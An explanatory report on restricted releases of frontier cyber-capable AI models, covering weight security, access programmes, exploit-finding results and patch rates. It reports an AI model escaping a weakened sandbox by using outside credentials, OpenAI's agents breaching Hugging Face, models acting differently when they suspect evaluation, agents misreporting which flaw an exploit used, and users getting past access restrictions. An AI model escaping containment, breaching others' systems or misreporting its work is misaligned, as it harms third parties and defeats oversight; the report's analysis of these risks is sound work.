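# Restricted early release of frontier AI models, and the security of the vendors and development environments around them

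## What is a restricted release, and what does it have to protect?

A restricted release is a stage at which only approved people or organisations may use an AI model. The practice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have released several of their strongest models this way, mainly because those models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. The approved organisations are called trusted partners, whether the developer or a government approved them. Developers hope to give them a head start, meaning that defenders have a capability for some time before attackers have a comparable one.

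Restricted release overlaps with two other terms, staged release and structured access. Staged release means making a model available in steps, each to more people or with more functions than the last. A restricted release is often an early step, though a developer can also stop there. Structured access means that people use a model through an interface the developer runs, so the developer can monitor, limit and withdraw that use. A developer can make a restricted release without structured access, for example by sending copies of a model to a few universities under contract. Structured access can also be open to everyone, as with a public chatbot, and the release is then not restricted.

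### Using a model and holding a copy

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer. A developer can keep the file on servers instead of distributing it, and let users send requests to the model through a website, or from their own programs through an application programming interface (API).

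Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer that hosts its model can, after release, watch usage, cap the number of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user or shut the model down. It can also improve the safeguards: the refusal training, automatic filters and monitoring that block or flag dangerous requests. It can do none of this for a downloaded copy. The safeguards are also cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

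Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that most are not fully open source because their developers withhold the training code and data. Licences offer little protection once the weights have been released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which users allegedly put to military uses that the licence forbade. Developers can hide a watermark in the weights, which can help them trace copies but not recover them, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that a user can defeat the watermark with some effort.

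A developer can quickly cut off access to a model it hosts. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic did this to comply with a Trump administration directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Meta could not withdraw Llama 4 in the same way because other people have copies of its weights on their own computers.

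Withdrawal stops future use of the model, but it cannot recall what users already got out of it, such as a working exploit or a large store of answers. Developers can use those answers to train another model so that it acquires some of the same abilities, which is called distillation.

### From GPT-2 to whole models held back

OpenAI ran the best-known early staged release in 2019. Its language model GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). OpenAI published the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger versions tended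 to write more coherent text, so OpenAI could use what it learned from a smaller one when deciding about the next. Meanwhile, four academic partners studied the model under a legal agreement, through a secure interface to the larger versions, or both.

When OpenAI published the last version of GPT-2, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The final step also looked small, because people in a Cornell University survey gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. It is hard to say how much the staging achieved. Students replicated GPT-2 during those nine months, and one group published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. The lack of misuse may be due as much to the model's modest abilities as to the delay. The staged release, which OpenAI called a "test case" for later developers, ended with the full weights permanently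 available on the internet.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes the release of GPT-2 as only "selective disclosure". He argues that software is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer that controls only the information has no good middle option, because users know either too little to run the system or enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, but anyone determined enough could find a substitute online. A developer also can't take information back once it is released, or stop recipients from passing it on.

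Shevlane's solution was to let people use a model while withholding the information behind it. This requires controls on use, which determine who may use the model and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape those rules. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users accessed through an API.

He raises the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that handing out copies lets each person use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it. I think the reply is sound, but it depends on an outside body that somebody still has to create. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already proposed one, a neutral board that would choose the early users so that testers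 would not fear losing access over unflattering findings. Five years later, Anthropic itself chose who could use its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, and outside researchers had to use public models instead, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) places release options on a scale from closed to open. She argues that "open or closed" poorly describes what developers do, and that each step towards openness makes audits and outside research easier but misuse harder to control.

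| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, sometimes not even news that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a period of time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Simple use on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | Meta's OPT-175B |
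| Fully open | Every component, including training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Solaiman treats "gating", the selection of users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. In her terms, the restricted releases of 2026 are mostly gated API access. She considers gated downloads unreliable because researchers share files within their circles. That is a problem for the proposal in *Beyond the Binary* to let only credentialed researchers download the most capable open models.

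Developers had kept whole models from the public before 2026, as Gopher shows, but it was new for one to withhold a finished model from general release while deploying it inside dozens of outside organisations. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its April announcement of the access programme, that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. With GPT-2, by contrast, the feared misuse was largely a forecast, and by August 2019 OpenAI already planned to publish the largest version within months. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document on the model's abilities and tests, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes was its first for a model it was not offering commercially.

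By November 2026 the arrangement had changed again. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that pass a check. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers (The Indian Express, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*). Anthropic's restriction now applies to a less filtered version of a model the public already uses, so anyone who stole the weights behind Fable would presumably have Mythos too.

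### Four things to protect

A restricted release has to protect the model's weights, the right to use it, confidential information about it, and the systems it can reach when it acts by itself.

A restricted release has to protect the model's weights first, because their loss is permanent. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after that hosted release. Stability AI already planned to publish them, so the leak did little more than make them public early. If a developer never intended to publish its model's weights, the same leak would end the restricted release.

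Users usually gain access to a model with a credential, such as a password, key or token. The system checks the credential but has limited information about the person using it. If an employee of a trusted partner lends a login to a friend, the friend can use the model too. Solaiman warned about shared logins and screen-sharing, but insisted that gating still creates a barrier. In 2026, people whom Anthropic had not approved gained access to Mythos Preview. Once a developer notices such access, it can cancel it in minutes.

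Confidential information covers how a developer built a model, what an unreleased model can do and, for a cyber model, which unfixed flaws it has found. This information can leak without a break-in. Outsiders used an evaluation tool from EleutherAI, a research collective, to work out the sizes of GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. Those sizes were a minor secret compared with an unpatched flaw in an operating system. For many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, Anthropic at first published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details.

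The systems a model can reach matter once it works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives the incident as background to OpenAI's new outside assessments. No intruder had to get into OpenAI for its own model to harm another company's computers.

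Anthropic tried to measure this tendency by running its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off space for running software). A model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These results need some caution because suspicion of being under evaluation appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

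Developers' published safety policies treat these dangers unevenly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, distinguish "containment measures", which guard against theft of a model or its own escape, from "deployment measures", which guard against misuse. They scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. On loss of control, the policies mostly described open research problems rather than safeguards. The scores measure written commitments, so actual practice could be better or worse.

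### Who reaches a model before the public

The developer's own staff are the first to use a new model. They work in the development environment, the systems on which a developer writes code, trains models and uses them internally before release. Anthropic's engineers, for example, carried out large software migrations with Fable 5.2 before its launch. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays an Axios report that unreleased models at both companies are far more capable than the public ones, and that Anthropic accepts that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

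Data contractors write examples for a model to learn from or rate its answers. They often work in a vendor environment, the computer systems through which outside firms work for a developer, sometimes with access to unreleased models. Relying on these firms exposes the developer to supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through a supplier or a software component it relies on. Outsiders can seldom tell which firms are involved. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including where they get human-made data and what instructions they give the people who produce it. The average score was about 41 out of 100, and training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

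Testing firms and government testers examine a model's abilities and behaviour, normally in an evaluation environment, a system meant to isolate the model from everything else. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the private organisations METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release.

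Some testers now get deeper access. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to material such as source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), as each assessment requires. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this was too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Her complaint about scrutiny is fair, but any further access given to assessors is also access that OpenAI has to secure.

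Many users reach a restricted model through a cloud host rather than directly from the developer. Participants in Anthropic's programme could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or through services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which each have their own staff and logins. The partner organisations also have employees, laptops and passwords that Anthropic does not manage. Anthropic began with eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records a later extension to about 150 more in over fifteen countries.

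## Why hold a model back, and how much time does it buy?

The usual case for restricting a cyber-capable model is the head-start argument. It assumes that the model can find software flaws attackers could use, that defenders who get it first can fix those flaws, that attackers have nothing comparable in the meantime, and that the fixes reach the people who run the software before attackers catch up.

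Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the June announcement that widened access to Mythos Preview, clearly states the case for holding a model back. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and hoped that defenders would use the interval to gain a permanent advantage. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar case in *The Defender's Window* after his company's agents had breached Hugging Face. He thought the incident showed what ordinary attackers would be able to do within months. Both companies sell the models in question, so outside evidence matters more here than their own claims.

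### Can the models find and use serious flaws?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most useful independent test. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

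In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, though with so few attempts, the rise from three may be partly luck. It also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower centres on industrial control systems, and the April version had got stuck in its ordinary office network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Before April, no model had finished either simulation.

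Both networks were easier targets than many real ones because the model started with network access, nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

A real attacker also has to get in, often through a flaw that the software's maintainers have not fixed. Anthropic tested this step by asking each model to turn flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser into exploits, meaning code that makes use of a flaw. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, though the Anthropic passage quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) does not give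 its number of attempts. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed all these flaws in the next version. The result therefore matters most for people who are slow to update, since an attacker with such a model could work from flaws that are already public.

Willison, an independent programmer, also checked one of Anthropic's best-known finds, a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview reportedly found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic had said that anyone could use the flaw to crash an OpenBSD server by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison found a matching fix dated 25 March 2026 and traced the surrounding code back 27 years. So the flaw was real, and the maintainers had fixed it before Anthropic announced the model, though crashing a server is much less serious than taking control of one.

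OpenAI has since shown how cheaply a model can do this work in bulk. In mid-October 2026 it ran a group of AI agents on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most cloud servers and every Android phone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages:

1. Agents picked out the security-relevant code that users with few privileges can reach, about 7% of the total.
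2. A second group searched that code and returned 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. Others tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724.
4. A last group wrote exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. After removing duplicates, OpenAI counted 948 separate flaws.

The run cost $1.2 million in API credits, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw. The older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited only 166 flaws with the same system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). These are OpenAI's own figures, and the 948 exploits would be useful only to an attacker who already had some access to a machine. The first premise still looks sound, but it is unclear how well the models would do against actively defended targets.

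### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Users are safer only once someone has fixed the flaws a model finds, but developers like to announce the number found. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Two months earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported 22 flaws from two weeks of work with Opus 4.6, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity.

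Firefox still had serious flaws after the 271 fixes. In November OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more, all previously unknown and rated high severity by Mozilla. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that several generations of frontier models had already helped to harden the browser. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the 81.

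Most of the other numbers are less encouraging. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic did not publish a total for how many flaws the partners had fixed, but it did publish figures, as of 22 May, for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

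| Stage of the open-source scan | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some of these flaws skipped the checking stage because maintainers asked for unchecked reports, and for those Anthropic used the model's own severity rating. The share patched was lower across flaws of every severity, at about 6%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, of which 97 were patched.

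Anthropic gave three reasons for the low numbers. Most reports were still inside the 90 days that finders usually allow before they publish a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The people fixing flaws already had too much work.

Later figures let us check the first reason, because the 90 days for anything reported by 22 May ran out in August. In early September, Patrick Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public records for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The total had grown to 26,153 findings. Anthropic's list of individual flaws had 2,736 entries and marked 202 as fixed, while its dashboard gave 421 fixes. If the higher number is right and all of those fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed about a quarter of the 1,596 reports made by that date after more than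 90 days. Some of the rest were invalid, since Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries by then, but the deadline clearly wasn't the main problem.

Garrity also found that Claude overrates the severity of the flaws it discovers. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Any count of serious flaws based on the model's own ratings is therefore likely to be too high.

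The Linux results from November follow the same pattern. Ten days after the scan began, maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of the kernel and had patches pending for another 43. A further 299 were under public discussion, which attackers can also read. OpenAI can't take credit for all of this progress, because The Indian Express reports that only 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown.

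### Why fixing is slower than finding

A model can search code continuously, but people have to check its findings. For each open-source flaw, Anthropic or a security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. Maintainers then have to design, test and release a patch. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That is hard to manage when several reports arrive at once.

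Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the number of vulnerabilities per kernel release rose from around 500 for version 6.9 to nearly 2,000 for version 7.2, and that the work is overwhelming developers. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, already had a backlog before Mythos Preview came out. In *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, he says he had not reported several hundred possible kernel flaws because he had not yet confirmed them and did not want to send maintainers "potential slop".

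People need to check the agents' findings. In an early stage of OpenAI's Linux work, its agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the one assigned. A maintainer who trusted such a report could fix the wrong flaw. OpenAI now has people review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending it on, so although its agents can write patches quickly, human review limits how fast they go out.

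Organisations fix flaws much faster when they own the code and pay people to maintain it. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product built on one of Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster than open-source projects because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla's record fits this explanation. The second premise of the head-start argument therefore holds for well-staffed partners but is much weaker for the volunteer projects those partners also rely on.

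More money and staff could narrow the gap. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme the company has started, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check findings before maintainers see them and help write the fixes. Deleting code is another remedy. According to TechSpot, most recently recorded kernel flaws are minor or sit in obsolete drivers and features, and maintainers have removed a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an outdated telephone standard.

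### How soon do attackers catch up?

The head start ends when attackers can use a comparable model without effective safeguards. They might steal one or get past a developer's controls, but an open-weight model would suit them best because no developer controls it. A rival company's hosted model shortens the head start only if its safeguards are weak.

Rivals were close behind from the beginning. GPT-5.5 had 3 completions out of 10 in May, equal to Mythos Preview's result in April. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months was about "many other AI companies" and counted from June, which makes it 8 to 14 months from the first restricted release in April. The forecast is weaker evidence than a test result. Anthropic also has a reason to present the interval as short, because urgency helps it recruit partners, although a short interval makes the restriction look less worthwhile.

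Attackers can be dangerous with models weaker than the best ones. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* says that agents can already carry out long cyber operations by abusing open-weight models, but that defenders still have a head start.

AISI's work on task length helps explain how both can be true. AISI timed or estimated how long human experts need for a set of hacking tasks, then worked out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, a model 4.7 months behind the leader can still help an attacker with tasks half as long, and one about nine months behind can help with tasks a quarter as long.

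The estimate is rough because AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the models can do, and because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how far ahead it is. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also beat the earlier trend, and AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up permanently. If it has, a lag of the same length now means a bigger difference in ability.

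The unapproved users of Mythos Preview reportedly got around the restriction on the day Anthropic announced the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). They do not seem to have used it for attacks, but the third premise depends on nobody in their position doing so.

### How much time is enough?

The number of flaws left unfixed when a head start ends depends on its length and on how fast maintainers fix them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 flaws on the first day, and maintainers fix half of those remaining every two months. After *t* months, 1,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/2) flaws remain, which is 250 after four months and about 88 after seven.

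A fix protects users only once they install it. If fixes take another month to reach users, their machines still have as many open flaws as maintainers had left to fix a month earlier. That leaves about 354 open flaws after four months and 125 after seven. The table also includes a slower case, in which maintainers need six months to fix half the flaws.

| Illustrative case | Open after 4 months | Open after 7 months |
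|---|---|---|
| Half fixed every 2 months | 250 | 88 |
| The same, plus a month to reach users | 354 | 125 |
| Half fixed every 6 months | 630 | 445 |
| The same, plus a month to reach users | 707 | 500 |

In this example, faster fixing helps more than a longer head start. Three extra months at the slow rate still leave 445 flaws, while the fast rate leaves 250 after four months. Open-source maintainers probably fix flaws at closer to the slow rate, or even more slowly. At the fast rate, they would have fixed 82% of the flaws after five months, but Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes against 26,153 findings after about that long. The comparison is unfair to the maintainers because many of those findings were minor, unconfirmed or recent, but only a very large correction would bring the share fixed up to 82%.

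The calculation leaves out two things. An attacker may need only one good flaw, so fixing 90% of them does not cut the danger by 90%. The number of flaws is also not fixed at 1,000. A stronger model finds flaws that its predecessor missed, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox, so defenders have to start fixing them again with each new generation. That makes a permanent advantage for defenders less likely, unless developers also use the models to check new code before they release it, as many of Anthropic's partners have begun to do.

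### Would older models have found the same flaws?

Holding back Mythos Preview achieves little if attackers can find the same flaws with a model they already have, and there is good evidence that they can find some of those flaws. Opus 4.6, an older public model, had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Anthropic says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws. Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models.

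Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for the Firefox flaws 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so twice. It also outperformed every earlier model in AISI's simulations. Mozilla's jump from 22 flaws to 271 suggests that Mythos Preview was better at finding them as well, though nobody has shown that Mozilla put the same effort into both rounds. A flaw is also easier to find again once somebody has published it, because the searcher knows where to look.

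Schneier's objection is probably too sweeping, then, but it holds for discovery, which had spread before the restriction began. A restriction can't do much to delay discovery, though it can delay cheap and reliable exploitation.

### Is the danger exaggerated?

In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Schneier considers Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it instead of releasing the details. Even Willison, who supports the restriction, grants that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz.

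Altman's charge is less convincing now. He runs Anthropic's main competitor, and seven months later his company gave GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers and published impressive numbers about its finds. Both companies could be exaggerating, but Anthropic did not grade the results of AISI's simulations, and OpenBSD's maintainers patched the reported flaw, so it was very likely real.

Schneier's complaint is harder to answer. Anthropic says it cannot publish details of unfixed flaws without endangering users. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check most of the claims for months. The results they have been able to check are mixed. Garrity recounts the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl. Of the five findings Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

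Willison quotes Stenberg and the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman on the sudden improvement in AI-written security reports. Both were describing the time before Mythos Preview was announced, so their accounts are evidence that AI bug-hunting in general had become serious, but little evidence about this model. The marketing objection is fair about the totals of flaws found, but it does little to weaken the evidence that these models can attack real software.

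### What about defenders who are left out?

A restricted release gives a better tool to only some defenders. By June about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Organisations without access can use public models, but those models' safeguards also hinder legitimate work. In one OpenAI test of remote exploitation, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, with a more limited form of approved access, refused all of them.

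Anthropic responds that it chose partners whose software everyone else depends on. It estimates that a major attack on most of the organisations added in June could affect more than 100 million people. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a small business outside Glasswing gets the fix with its next update. On this view, outsiders are better off than they would be if nobody had the model or if everyone, including attackers, had it.

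This works only for shared software. A patch to Firefox does nothing for a hospital's own booking system or a factory network that was badly configured ten years ago. The owners of those systems also have more updates to install, and they become easier targets if they fall behind, because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixed. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller companies could suffer disproportionately from AI-driven attacks because they may not keep up. A longer head start helps such organisations only if someone uses the time to reach them, so it matters a great deal who gets early access.

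## How do the access programmes work, and who gets in?

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide who may use their restricted models. In April 2026 Anthropic chose a small group of organisations to work with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI instead invited security professionals to apply, and gave approved applicants versions of its models that refuse fewer requests. By November the companies' programmes had become much more alike.

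### Anthropic's selected partners

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with eleven partners. Seven were large technology companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom. The others were two security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The first group also included other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

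Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a run of 100 million tokens, the cap in some of AISI's tests, would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discount. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic picked the members. It says many of those it added in June came from industries with little presence in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reports that each member had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic's announcement did not list these requirements, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict they were.

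### One model under two names

In the same announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards good enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. About a week later, it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that months of work had made the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". More than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks thought competition was part of the reason for the release. The testing is some evidence for Anthropic's account, but the short time between the company's two statements makes Boehm's explanation more plausible.

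Fable relies on classifiers, automatic filters that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes another safeguard, which makes Fable 5 less useful to anyone who appears to be building a competing frontier model, without notifying them.

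Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted. Jacobs, in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, reports that its first users included cyber defenders and some biology researchers. Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and users of either had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

Fable and Mythos reached version 5.2 in November. Fable still blocks exploit writing, most biology research and penetration testing (simulated attacks to find a system's weaknesses). According to Help Net Security, Opus 4.8 now answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and the newer Opus 5 answers those on biology. Organisations that need more can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval may not unlock everything, since Anthropic said in June that the cyber programme grants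 such capabilities "for specific cyberdefense tasks".

Anthropic's business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the Cyber Verification Program, but only inside Claude Security, a code scanner that monitors changes to the code and tracks whether anyone has fixed the flaws it finds. This is presumably safer than giving customers unrestricted use of the model. But a list of flaws in somebody else's code would still help an attacker, so the arrangement depends on Anthropic checking whose code a customer scans.

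### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can help analysts inspect finished programs for malicious code. Users had to go through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's scheme for vetting defenders.

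In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with requests about a published flaw in React Server Components, a piece of web software:

- The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions.
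- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not aim it at a live website.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack on the live website as well, and tested it on a local server.

OpenAI had trained this first preview mainly to be more permissive, so approved users were getting a model that refused less but was not necessarily more capable. OpenAI did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

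In August OpenAI divided the scheme into two tiers, Blue and Red, under the name Daybreak. Filters around a model can block a request, or the model itself can refuse because of its training. Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, loosens the filters on general-purpose models. Red adds cyber models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference because it removes the filters, but the model itself still refused. The test did not cover everyday defensive work such as reviewing code or analysing malware, where Blue may help much more.

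Blue now offers less on newer models. In August it loosened the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI then counted among its frontier models. But by late November, OpenAI applied its standard safeguards to Blue users of GPT-6 Astra and several later models.

| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
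| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Available to every Red organisation |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Needs separate approval |

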